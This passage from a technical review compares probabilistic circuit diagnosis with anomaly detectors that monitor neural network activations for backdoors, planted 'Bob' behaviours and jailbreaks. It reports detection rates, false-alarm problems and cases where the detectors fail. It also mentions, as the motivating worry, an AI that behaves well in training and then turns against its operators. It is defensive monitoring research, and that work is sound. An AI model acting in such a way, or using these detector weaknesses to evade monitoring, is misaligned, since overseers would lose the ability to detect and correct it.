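|---|---|---|
| As the stated rates imply | 1.98 | 3 |
| All eight equally likely | 4.38 | 3 |
| Always the last one | 7 | 3 |

Good rates reduce the number of readings by about one, but misleading rates can add four. In a chain of 64 inverters with similarly misleading rates, the entropy rule could take 63 readings where halving takes six. Bayes' rule doesn't correct the error, because each reading only rules out suspects and doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain, which are set by the rates.

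If the rates are right in some cases, and all eight inverters are equally likely in the rest, the entropy rule has a better average than halving the list only when the rates are right in more than about 58% of cases. So the rates don't have to be very trustworthy to be worth using, but a technician who suspects they are no better than guesses should probably halve the list.

A third rule, risk optimization (RIO), comes from a 2013 paper by Rodler and colleagues. It combines the entropy and split-in-half scores and changes their weights as the diagnosis proceeds. A crude version would work well in the chain. Suppose the program starts with the entropy rule but switches to halving if the first two readings clear only one inverter each. It would then need at most five readings to find the broken inverter, instead of seven. If the stated rates were right, the switch would raise the average number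 of readings from 1.98 to about 2.2 at most, which seems a small increase for protection against bad rates.

### When the treatment of uncommitted candidates changes the choice

Correct failure rates still don't settle which point to measure, because GDE must also assume something about how broken components behave. It can give an uncommitted candidate a likelihood of 1 or of 1/m. In the circuit with unequal rates, these two assumptions put different diagnoses first after F = 10 and G = 12. Applying the cost formula to both sets of posteriors shows that they also lead to different measurements:

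| Point | Cost with uncommitted likelihood 1 | Cost with uncommitted likelihood 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Y | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Z | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With a likelihood of 1, [A2, M2] has a probability of 0.549, and measuring Y would distinguish it from [A1] and [M1]. With a likelihood of 1/16, [A1] and [M1] are the most probable diagnoses, so X is the better measurement.

If A2 and M2 are the broken components, reading Y first points to them at once, while starting with X takes a second reading. If M1 is broken, the reverse is true. The wrong choice adds about one reading, which fits de Kleer and Williams's experience that the simplification rarely affects how many measurements GDE needs. In larger circuits, the wrong choice may add more. In Siddiqi and Huang's experiments, reading the most uncertain wire worked badly, probably in part because that rule doesn't account for uncommitted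 candidates.

### Faults with a shared cause

Counting the smallest candidates assumes that components fail independently, as the product formula does, so both underestimate the probability of a diagnosis whose components can fail from a shared cause.

Such a cause could have changed the outcome in the example circuit. Suppose again that some common event, such as a power surge, breaks A2 and M2 together with probability 0.001, on top of the usual failure rate of 0.01 for every component. These are the posteriors after F = 10, G = 12 and X = 6, with an uncommitted likelihood of 1:

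| Candidate | Independent failures only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| [A1] | 0.942 | 0.858 |
| [A2, M2] | 0.0095 | 0.095 |

With a stopping threshold of 0.9, a technician who knew about the shared cause would keep measuring instead of replacing A1, and reading Y would then rule out [A1].

Estimating a probability for every combination of failures would take too much data, but a *known* shared cause adds only one more probability to estimate. For example, if A2 and M2 share a power supply, the model can include the supply as an extra component and make the rules for A2 and M2 depend on it. A failed supply then counts as a single fault that can break both, and the product formula still applies because the supply fails independently of everything else.

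This doesn't help with causes that nobody has thought of, such as a bad batch of adders. If the device might have such a history, it would be sensible to require a higher probability before accepting a single-fault diagnosis.

### Searching for the most probable candidates

A device with 3,000 components has 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of broken parts, too many for any program to list, so de Kleer and Williams propose a best-first search. As long as every component is more likely to work than to fail, adding a broken component to a set lowers its prior probability. The search can therefore start with the empty set and add components one at a time, always extending the most probable set it has reached. It adds each set that is consistent with the observations to its list of candidates.

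The search finds candidates in order of decreasing probability and gives the ratio between any two of them, but not the probability of either. A candidate's posterior is its weight divided by the total weight of the remaining candidates, including those the search never reached. De Kleer and Williams note that without this normalizing constant, we can't tell whether a candidate is really probable.

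In the example circuit, after the measurements F = 10 and G = 12, the search finds [A1] and [M1]. The next candidates are 99 times less probable, so a program that keeps only candidates with at least a tenth of the highest probability stops there. If it rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, each becomes 0.5 instead of the correct 0.478, which is a harmless error. The error becomes serious after X = 6, when only [A1] is left on the list and its probability becomes 1 instead of 0.942. The program then has no basis for measuring Y, even though the true diagnosis, [A2, M2], is missing from its list.

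We can bound this error without finding the other candidates, because the priors of all 32 sets add up to 1. The empty set and the five single faults account for 0.9990, so any candidates among the other 26 sets have a combined prior of at most 0.00098. [A1] has a prior of 0.0096, so its posterior after X = 6 must be at least 0.0096/(0.0096 + 0.00098), or about 0.907. This bound can be useless on a larger device. In a circuit of 160 gates that each fail 10% of the time, the sets with at most one broken gate have a combined prior of about one in a million.

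Short lists work best when components are very reliable. In *On Learning Compressed Diagnosis Classifiers*, Provan wants to fit a diagnostic program into the limited memory of an aerospace processor by storing only the most probable diagnoses. He cites a theorem that if each of a device's n components fails with probability at most 1/(n + 1), the n + 1 most probable combinations of working and broken components hold more than 2/e of the total probability, or about 74%. (The paper prints the fraction in this condition upside down.) For a device with 3,000 components, 3,001 combinations would cover that share if each component fails in at most one in 3,001 cases.

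But the theorem describes probabilities before any symptoms appear. In the example circuit, the six most probable sets start with 99.9% of the probability. Once Y = 4 is observed, the readings have eliminated all six, so the true diagnosis must be in the remaining 0.1%. Such cases are rare if the failure rates are right, but a program that has permanently discarded the improbable diagnoses can't diagnose them.

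A program that can search again for diagnoses has to do so after many of its measurements. Reiter asked in 1987 whether it could reuse the search tree from the previous round, and *DynamicHS* (Rodler, 2020) presents an algorithm that does. Rodler tested it on 20 faulty knowledge bases (collections of logical statements about some subject). Each statement counts as a component, and a diagnosis is a set of statements that may be wrong. The algorithm found the same diagnoses as rebuilding the tree and took less time in 96% of the diagnostic sessions, with a median saving of 52% across the test scenarios. But deciding whether a list is missing any minimal diagnosis is NP-hard, so a program may be unable to determine whether its list is complete.

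Starting with the smallest sets also becomes impractical when many components are broken. A circuit with 160 gates has about 820 million possible sets of five broken gates. Conflicts rule out many of them, but *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* found that the work of the exact search programs it tested grew exponentially with the number of faults. The paper's own program, SAFARI, instead starts with a random diagnosis that may mark too many components as broken. It then tries marking them as healthy one at a time, keeping each change that is still consistent with the observations. Under a weak fault model, this leads efficiently to a minimal diagnosis. SAFARI was orders of magnitude faster than two exact programs on circuits with several faults, and its search effort did not appear to depend on the number of faults. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the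 diagnosis with the fewest faults, or the most probable one.

De Kleer (1991), in *Focusing on Probable Diagnoses*, reports that a carefully designed program made model-based diagnosis practical for devices with about 3,000 components. Without such care, he writes, the method requires too much computation to be useful beyond "a handful of components". Difficulty also depends on the number of faults, so a large device with one fault may be easier to diagnose than a much smaller one with ten. Pill and de Kleer, in *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms*, warn that a fair comparison of algorithms depends on the baseline, on representative test cases, and on whether one counts computation, measurements or repairs.

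### Probable diagnoses or a random sample

An incomplete list affects the choice of measurements as well as the ranking. Most programs estimate the value of a measurement from a few of the most probable diagnoses. Rodler compares this to predicting an election by polling only university professors, and gives a small example of how much the sample can matter. Four diagnoses have probabilities of 0.37, 0.28, 0.175 and 0.175, and there are two possible measurements:

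| Diagnoses used | Split of probability by the first measurement | Split by the second |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.72 to 0.28 |
| All except the most probable | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.55 to 0.45 |

The first measurement is better, but a program that misses the leading diagnosis will choose the second. A program that has the three most probable diagnoses would choose the first or rate the two measurements equally, depending on which of the two tied diagnoses it left out. This example favors a best-first sample, but a list of four diagnoses is too short to show how well the method works in general.

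Rodler (2022) studied the question on eight faulty knowledge bases with between 50 and 33,203 statements. Each had between 7 and 1,782 minimal diagnoses, few enough to compute them all and check estimates from a sample against the full list. The samples contained 2, 6, 10, 20 or 50 minimal diagnoses. In the three main types of sample, these were the most probable diagnoses, the least probable, or a random selection. Three further types came from a faster algorithm that only approximates these selections. Rodler combined every type and size of sample with four rules for choosing measurements, and ran ten diagnostic sessions for each combination on each knowledge base, 9,600 in all. Each session continued until only one minimal diagnosis was left.

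Random samples gave the best estimates of how many diagnoses a measurement would eliminate. The most probable diagnoses gave better estimates of the probability of each result, because a few of them often accounted for most of the total probability. With samples of ten, the median correlation between estimated and true values for the best type of sample was 0.83 for the number of diagnoses eliminated and 0.87 for the probability of each result.

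These estimates matter only if they reduce the number of measurements. The table ranks two of the six types of sample by how often they needed fewer measurements than the others, with 1 as the best:

| Rule for choosing measurements | Most probable diagnoses | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 5 |
| Split-in-half | 1 | 4 |
| RIO | 4 | 1 |
| Most probable singleton | 6 | 3 |

Samples of the most probable diagnoses were the best choice overall and when the sample had two or six members. With ten or more, other types of sample did better. The rankings show how often one type beat another but not by how much, so a type could rank first by winning often by small margins.

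The largest reported difference involved the "most probable singleton" rule, which selects the measurement most likely to eliminate as many diagnoses as possible. On one knowledge base with 90 minimal diagnoses, the rule took 58 measurements with samples of the 50 most probable diagnoses and 25 with random samples. Both numbers may be high because the rule, as its name suggests, tries to confirm one diagnosis at a time. If that diagnosis is wrong, the measurement may eliminate few others. Repeatedly halving the 90 diagnoses would take about seven measurements if suitable ones were available.

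The split-in-half result is harder to explain. This rule uses only the number of diagnoses that a measurement would eliminate, which random samples estimate better, yet it worked better with the most probable diagnoses. Rodler leaves this open, but suggests that good estimates don't always help because all four rules are based only on the next measurement, so even perfect estimates wouldn't lead to the best sequence of measurements. Larger samples also improved the estimates, but did not generally reduce the number of measurements.

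The study's failure rates were also artificial. Rodler assigned them at random, with higher rates for more complex statements, and then drew the true diagnosis at random from the full list, apparently ignoring those rates. The most probable diagnoses were therefore no more likely than others to include the true one. With accurate rates they would include it more often, so the study may understate their value.

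Drawing a truly random sample is also impractical for a large device, because Rodler's method first has to find every minimal diagnosis. Rodler recommends keeping the most probable diagnoses in programs that use the entropy or split-in-half rule, or that work with fewer than ten diagnoses at a time.

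## Anomaly scores over neural network activations

Researchers have no rules for checking a network's activations like those for checking a circuit, so they use examples. They choose a trusted set of inputs, on which they assume the network behaves normally, and record the activations these inputs produce. Each later input then gets an anomaly score, which measures how far its activations are from those of the trusted set.

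Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that a network produced in an internally unusual way compared with a trusted set, even though the output itself may look ordinary. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, credits Paul Christiano with posing the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "airplane". The classifier may have responded to the airplane, or to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that label. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is called the trigger.

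In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a task with a network, a supply of trusted inputs, and a supply of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. A detector may be given untrusted inputs in advance, but not labels showing which are anomalous. With those labels, the task would be ordinary supervised classification. The labels are missing in the cases that worry Jenner most, such as an AI system that behaves well throughout training and acts against its operators once it could succeed.

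Jenner acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition. Researchers therefore test detectors by planting an anomaly in a network and checking whether the detector finds it. Jenner warns that such tests may be poor proxies for real cases.

### One detector, step by step

A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the center of a set of points, relative to how widely the set spreads in that direction. It works in four steps:

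1. Run the network on every trusted input and record the activations at some layer as a vector x.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
4. Flag the input if D² exceeds a threshold.

With a single activation, D² is just the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

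Suppose a detector reads two activations, and four trusted inputs give the values (13, 13), (7, 7), (11, 9) and (9, 11). The mean is (10, 10). Each activation has a variance of (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. For an input whose activations differ from the mean by a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9

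| New input | a, b | D² |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | 2, 2 | (20 − 32 + 20)/9 = 0.89 |
| (12, 8) | 2, −2 | (20 + 32 + 20)/9 = 8 |

Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the mean, and every value lies within the trusted range of 7 to 13. The second input scores nine times higher because its activations moved in opposite directions. Similarly, the circuit reading G = 12 was the correct value for G but contradicted F = 10. That contradiction identified four suspect components, whereas D² doesn't show which activation is at fault, or whether anything is.

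If normal activations follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with this mean and covariance, D² exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2). A threshold of 5.99 would then flag 5% of normal inputs. It would flag (12, 8) but not (12, 12).

Real activations may not follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to set the threshold from the scores of trusted inputs that were left out of the fit. In the example, each of the four trusted inputs has a D² of 2. If we fit the mean and covariance to three of them and score the fourth, its D² is 8, the same as that of the flagged input, so four inputs are too few to set a threshold.

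### From two activations to thousands

A layer of the language model Llama 3 8B outputs 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has an inverse only if the trusted set contains more than 4,096 inputs.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 clean examples. They record how the activations change from each layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. Within a layer, they use the variances and ignore the covariances. This loses information; in the two-activation example, it would give both new inputs the same D² of 1.6. They then treat the layer scores (28 to 48, depending on the model) as a new vector and compute its Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix. A correction called Ledoit–Wolf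 shrinkage makes that matrix stable enough to invert. To set the threshold, they score each clean example with a matrix fitted to the other 199, and aim to flag 10% of normal inputs.

The tests covered 56 combinations of language model, backdoor and task. The detector missed an average of 0.7% to 4.2% of triggered inputs, depending on the model. These averages exclude two combinations in which the model also misbehaved on clean inputs. Including them raises the average to 9.4% for Llama 3 8B and 6.8% for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B. The detector adds almost no computing time, but it blocked 12% to 16% of clean inputs, which is more than the intended 10% and more than most companies would accept in a product.

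### Other families of detectors

Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

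| Family | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | The mean and covariance of the trusted activations | Distance from the mean, relative to the trusted spread |
| Local outlier factor | The activations of every trusted input | How isolated the new input is, compared with its nearest neighbors |
| Range counting | The normal range of each neuron | The number of neurons outside their range |
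| Attribution-based | Estimated effects of parts of the network on its output | A Mahalanobis or local outlier score for those effects |
| Whole-batch, or offline | Trusted activations and a batch of unlabeled test inputs | A score that also uses what the test inputs have in common |

The local outlier factor is useful when normal inputs form several clusters. The overall mean may then lie in a gap between clusters, and an anomalous input in that gap would have a small Mahalanobis distance but no close neighbors.

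Range counting takes the least computation of the methods in the table. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) tested it on 12 tabular datasets, where its AUROC averaged at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best other method. Range counting would miss (12, 8) in the two-activation example, because both values are within their normal ranges. The paper's image tests were also easier than mechanistic anomaly detection, because the anomalies were unfamiliar kinds of images, such as astronomical images given to a classifier of everyday objects.

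Attribution-based detectors use the effects of activations on the output instead of the activations' values. An activation can have an unusual value without affecting the output, or a normal value but an unusual effect. Activation patching measures an activation's effect by replacing it with its value from another input and measuring the change in the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate many of these effects at once, which is much faster. The estimated effects for each input form a vector, which a detector can score in the same way as raw activations.

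A whole-batch detector can find a direction in which many test inputs are unusual. Suppose a detector uses 100 uncorrelated activations, each with a variance of 1 on normal inputs, and the anomaly always shifts them by 3 units in the same direction. On normal inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift adds only 9 to that average, so the AUROC is about 0.67. Distance along the shifted direction alone would give about 0.97. A detector that scores inputs one at a time can't identify that direction, but in a large batch the anomalous inputs create extra variance along it. A score called quantum entropy combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest extra variance.

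### Language models with two ways of answering

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests many such detectors on models trained to answer as well as they can when the prompt contains the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For addition, for example, the rule is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the Bob answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Each detector's trusted set contains only Alice answers, and the detector has to flag Bob answers.

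In the same group's earlier version of the experiment, simple detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95. But that version used only two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing whether "Alice" was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that called for correct answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted set contained only easy questions and four of the names that called for correct answers. The test set contained hard questions and 12 other names of each kind, so normal test inputs also differed somewhat from trusted ones. This made the test more realistic and, on most tasks, harder.

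They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, separately on each task. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors they tried, with the best result in parentheses:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
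| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic but unevenly on other tasks, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The best results overstate how well detection would work in practice, because nobody could know in advance which detector and layer would work best for a task.

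Some of the low scores came from the models or the data rather than from the detectors. Llama did not reliably learn to treat the two kinds of names differently in the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, so even normal test inputs looked unusual. The city populations task had a similar imbalance, but that can't fully explain the score of 0.49 for Llama, because the score for Mistral was 0.91. The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where the models did learn Bob's rule but most detectors did no better than chance.

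Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet detectors still separated the two kinds of prompts. For most detectors, AUROC was about the same whether or not Alice and Bob would agree on a question. A detector of unusual mechanisms should flag Bob's reasoning even when his answer is right, but a detector that responded to the kind of name would give the same result, even if the name didn't change how the model reached its answer.

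### Attributions, whole batches and Llama

Averaged over tasks, no family of detectors stands out among those that score one input at a time:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis, attributions | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Local outlier factor, attributions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Quantum entropy, activations (whole batch) | 0.94 | 0.79 |

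EleutherAI had hoped that attributions would do better, because they reflect how the model arrives at its answer. Its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. There were exceptions, such as the implication task, where attributions worked notably better for Mistral. Combining attributions with activations did not significantly improve detection.

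Using several detectors may add less than expected. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local outlier detectors correlated at 0.97 when both used activations. An attribution-based detector correlated at only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector, so it is more likely to succeed where the others fail.

Scoring whole batches helped more. In its first update, on Mistral, EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.87 for the best detector that scored one input at a time and 0.94 for quantum entropy, which scored batches. These experiments suit batch scoring because Bob always uses the same rule within a task, so his answers can shift the activations in a common direction. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. A batch detector also can't stop the first harmful output, because it must collect a batch before scoring anything.

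EleutherAI had set aside Llama 3.1 8B to check its methods on a second model, and in its second update it calls the results on that model "discouraging". Detection was poor on every task outside arithmetic, although Llama was the more capable model and had clearly learned Bob's behavior on some of those tasks. The best predictor of success was the distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations relative to the activations' overall spread, and this was smaller in Llama. Normalizing flows and sparse autoencoders, which are more elaborate ways of representing the activations, did no better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

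The separation result suggests a limit that better scoring may not remove. If a model uses a different rule but its activations barely change, a detector that reads those activations has little evidence of the difference. It might do better at another layer, but choosing which activations to read is a separate problem from scoring them.

### Asking whether trusted inputs account for an output

Scores on activations can also miss behavior that someone has disguised. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani measure how far the trusted inputs account for the network's behavior on a new input, without using activations. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records how the loss on each input changes, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from a given answer. If the network uses the same internal mechanism on two inputs, a change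 that damages that mechanism should raise the loss on both.

For a new input, nobody may know the right answer, so Keenan and colleagues use the network's own original answer. This also keeps the focus on what the network actually did. They correlate the losses on the new input with those on each trusted input and, in the simplest version, average the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous. Here is an invented example with four changes to the weights:

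| Input | Loss after each change | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | – |
| New, same mechanism | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| New, different mechanism | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 |

In practice, the method uses hundreds or thousands of changes, chosen so that the weights stay close to their trained values.

Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work on backdoors because a hidden mechanism must not disturb normal behavior, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the loss on clean inputs. They confirmed this pattern in a small network with about 12,500 weights, but it still needs to be checked in large ones.

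Their main test is BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors. It rates a defense by how much it lowers the attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered images on which the backdoor works, and how much accuracy on clean images it costs:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If attack success or clean accuracy rises, its drop counts as zero. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets close to 1. For example, if a defense cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 88%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't improve its rating by rejecting everything.

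The best version of functional attribution that scores one image at a time averaged a rating of 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. If two methods reduce clean accuracy by the same amount, a difference of 0.10 means that the higher-rated one lowers attack success by 20 percentage points more. Two other versions of functional attribution averaged 0.89 and 0.91, so the lead doesn't depend on choosing the best of the three. A version that compares all the test images with one another reached 0.97.

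These figures are for classifiers with the backdoor in 5% of their training images. At 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the strongest alternative, neither much better than doing nothing. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector, including STRIP, its highest rating. The comparison between functional attribution and STRIP is therefore fair, but choosing thresholds this way requires knowing which images contain the trigger, so a real user would probably do worse with either.

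Functional attribution's advantage was larger on language models. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to give a fixed hostile reply when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.98 for functional attribution. When the trigger was a simple phrase, the Mahalanobis detector reached 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well, and functional attribution reached 1.00.

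They also report a perfect AUROC for separating Alice from Bob. This is limited evidence because the task was addition, on which other detectors also reached 1.00, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The result also comes from the version that has access to the whole test set. A test on the sentiment task, where most detectors failed, would be more informative.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector on every input and functional attribution only on those it flags. This would save time, but any anomaly the fast detector missed would go undetected.

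### Results from late 2026

The most recent results have similar AUROCs on newer models, but they also show how much AUROC can conceal. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. This is a somewhat different task, since the anomaly is unsafe content and not necessarily an unusual mechanism. The averages for their five larger models, from Llama 3 8B to Gemma 4 26B, are:

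| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 48% |
| Mixture of several normal distributions | 0.90 | 61% |
| Their best new method | 0.91 | 62% |
| Linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples | 0.99 | 94% |

The new method uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. It then groups similar safe examples and learns which features matter in each group. Its AUROC is only 0.02 higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance, but it catches noticeably more unsafe inputs at the same false-alarm rate. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, is far better than either if there are labeled examples of the kind of unsafe input that will occur.

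A simpler version of Chen and colleagues' method performed poorly when they added two kinds of unfamiliar but harmless text to the test. Its AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across six models, and a value below 0.5 means that safe inputs tended to score higher than unsafe ones. Adjusting the scores with labels for 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar harmless data raised the AUROC to at least 0.96, but the main appeal of these detectors was that they needed no unsafe examples.

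Two other 2026 papers look for backdoors in language models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports that single sparse-autoencoder features detected unfamiliar types of backdoor with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 on four models, and that detectors using ordinary activations transferred less reliably. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares a suspect model with a clean one tuned to have similar activations on harmless prompts. The method scores prompts in groups of ten, so it is better suited to auditing a model than to blocking a single output.

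A threshold chosen on one dataset can also flag too many harmless inputs on another. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers used 200 prompts from a curated dataset to choose thresholds that should flag 5% of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the model.

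Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors missed many attacks at those thresholds. On Llama 3, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.92 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them. The two figures are compatible. If every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would catch none of the attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the highest average AUROC was 0.96.

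The choice of reference examples can matter as much as the method. The same detector compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of reference prompts while keeping the test prompts fixed, and the share of one family of jailbreaks that the detector caught on Mistral 7B varied from 0% to 100%. They recommend reporting results over several draws, separately for each kind of attack and at a stated false-alarm rate.

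## Why an anomaly score is not yet a probability of fault

GDE produces probabilities, whereas an anomaly detector produces a distance. Bayes' rule shows what it would take to turn the distance into a probability. If an input produces the activations x, then

p(fault | x) / p(normal | x) = [p(fault) / p(normal)] × [p(x | fault) / p(x | normal)]

The posterior odds that the network has gone wrong on this input equal the prior odds of a fault multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The prior odds depend on how common faults are. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed activations x given a fault, divided by their probability given normal behavior. A detector fitted to a trusted set estimates only the denominator of that ratio, p(x | normal).

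### From squared distance to log odds

Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution (the usual bell curve) in d dimensions, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logarithm of their density is

log p(x | normal) = −D²/2 − (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det Σ

Here D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and det Σ, the determinant of the covariance matrix, measures the overall spread of the activations. Nobody knows how faulty activations are distributed, so suppose they are spread evenly over a region of volume V that includes x. Then p(x | fault) = 1/V, and

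log posterior odds = D²/2 + c

c = log prior odds + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ − log V

Under these two assumptions, ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by probability of fault. The idea dates back at least to *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994), which measured how far new inputs differed from a network's training data in a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that Bishop interpreted a low-density score as a comparison with a uniform alternative.

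The uniform alternative has the same role as GDE's 1/m rule, which treats all m possible values as equally likely when a candidate predicts none of them. But an engineer can count the values that a digital signal can take, whereas V is a guess. The two-activation detector from the previous section shows how much the guess matters. Its determinant is 9, so the likelihood ratio is 6π e^(D²/2) / V:

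| Assumed range of each activation under a fault | V | Ratio for (12, 12) | Ratio for (12, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 400 | 0.074 | 2.6 |
| 0 to 100 | 10,000 | 0.0029 | 0.10 |

The detector flags (12, 8) in both cases because its threshold doesn't depend on V. But with the wider range, normal behavior is ten times as likely as a fault to produce these activations, so they are evidence against a fault.

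The shape of the alternative distribution matters as well as its size. Scott and Blanchard (2009) show in *Novelty detection* that thresholding the normal density is the best possible rule if anomalies are uniformly distributed, but can do arbitrarily badly if they aren't. For example, if a fault always pushed both activations to about 10, the faulty inputs would have the lowest scores.

### Changing the coordinates

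Even "evenly spread" has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how one writes the activations down. Suppose a single activation x lies between 0 and 1 and has the density 2x on normal inputs. Someone else records the same activation as z = x⁴, which loses no information. The density of z is the density of x divided by the slope 4x³:

| | x = 0.1 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal density of x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
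| Normal density of z | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities would rank 0.1 as the more anomalous value in the first row and 0.9 in the second. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking by density, so the problem remains even if the detector uses the true density. In one of their examples, a nearly black image contains a few white pixels, which most people would call the anomalies. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colors that their density is as high as the black pixels' density, and the detector flags a dark gray instead.

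The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes to match. A nonlinear change such as x⁴ can alter the distance, and neural networks apply nonlinear functions between their layers.

A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because both densities are divided by the same slope. If faulty values are uniform in x, the ratio at x = 0.1 is 5, and it remains 5 after both densities are converted to z. But assuming instead that faulty values are uniform in z gives a ratio of 0.02. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend ratios, but acknowledge that they require an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

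Scott and Blanchard replace the guess with data. They assume that a fraction r of a batch of unlabeled inputs is faulty and that the rest have the same distribution as the trusted set. In that case,

p(x | unlabeled) / p(x | trusted) = (1 − r) + r × p(x | fault) / p(x | normal)

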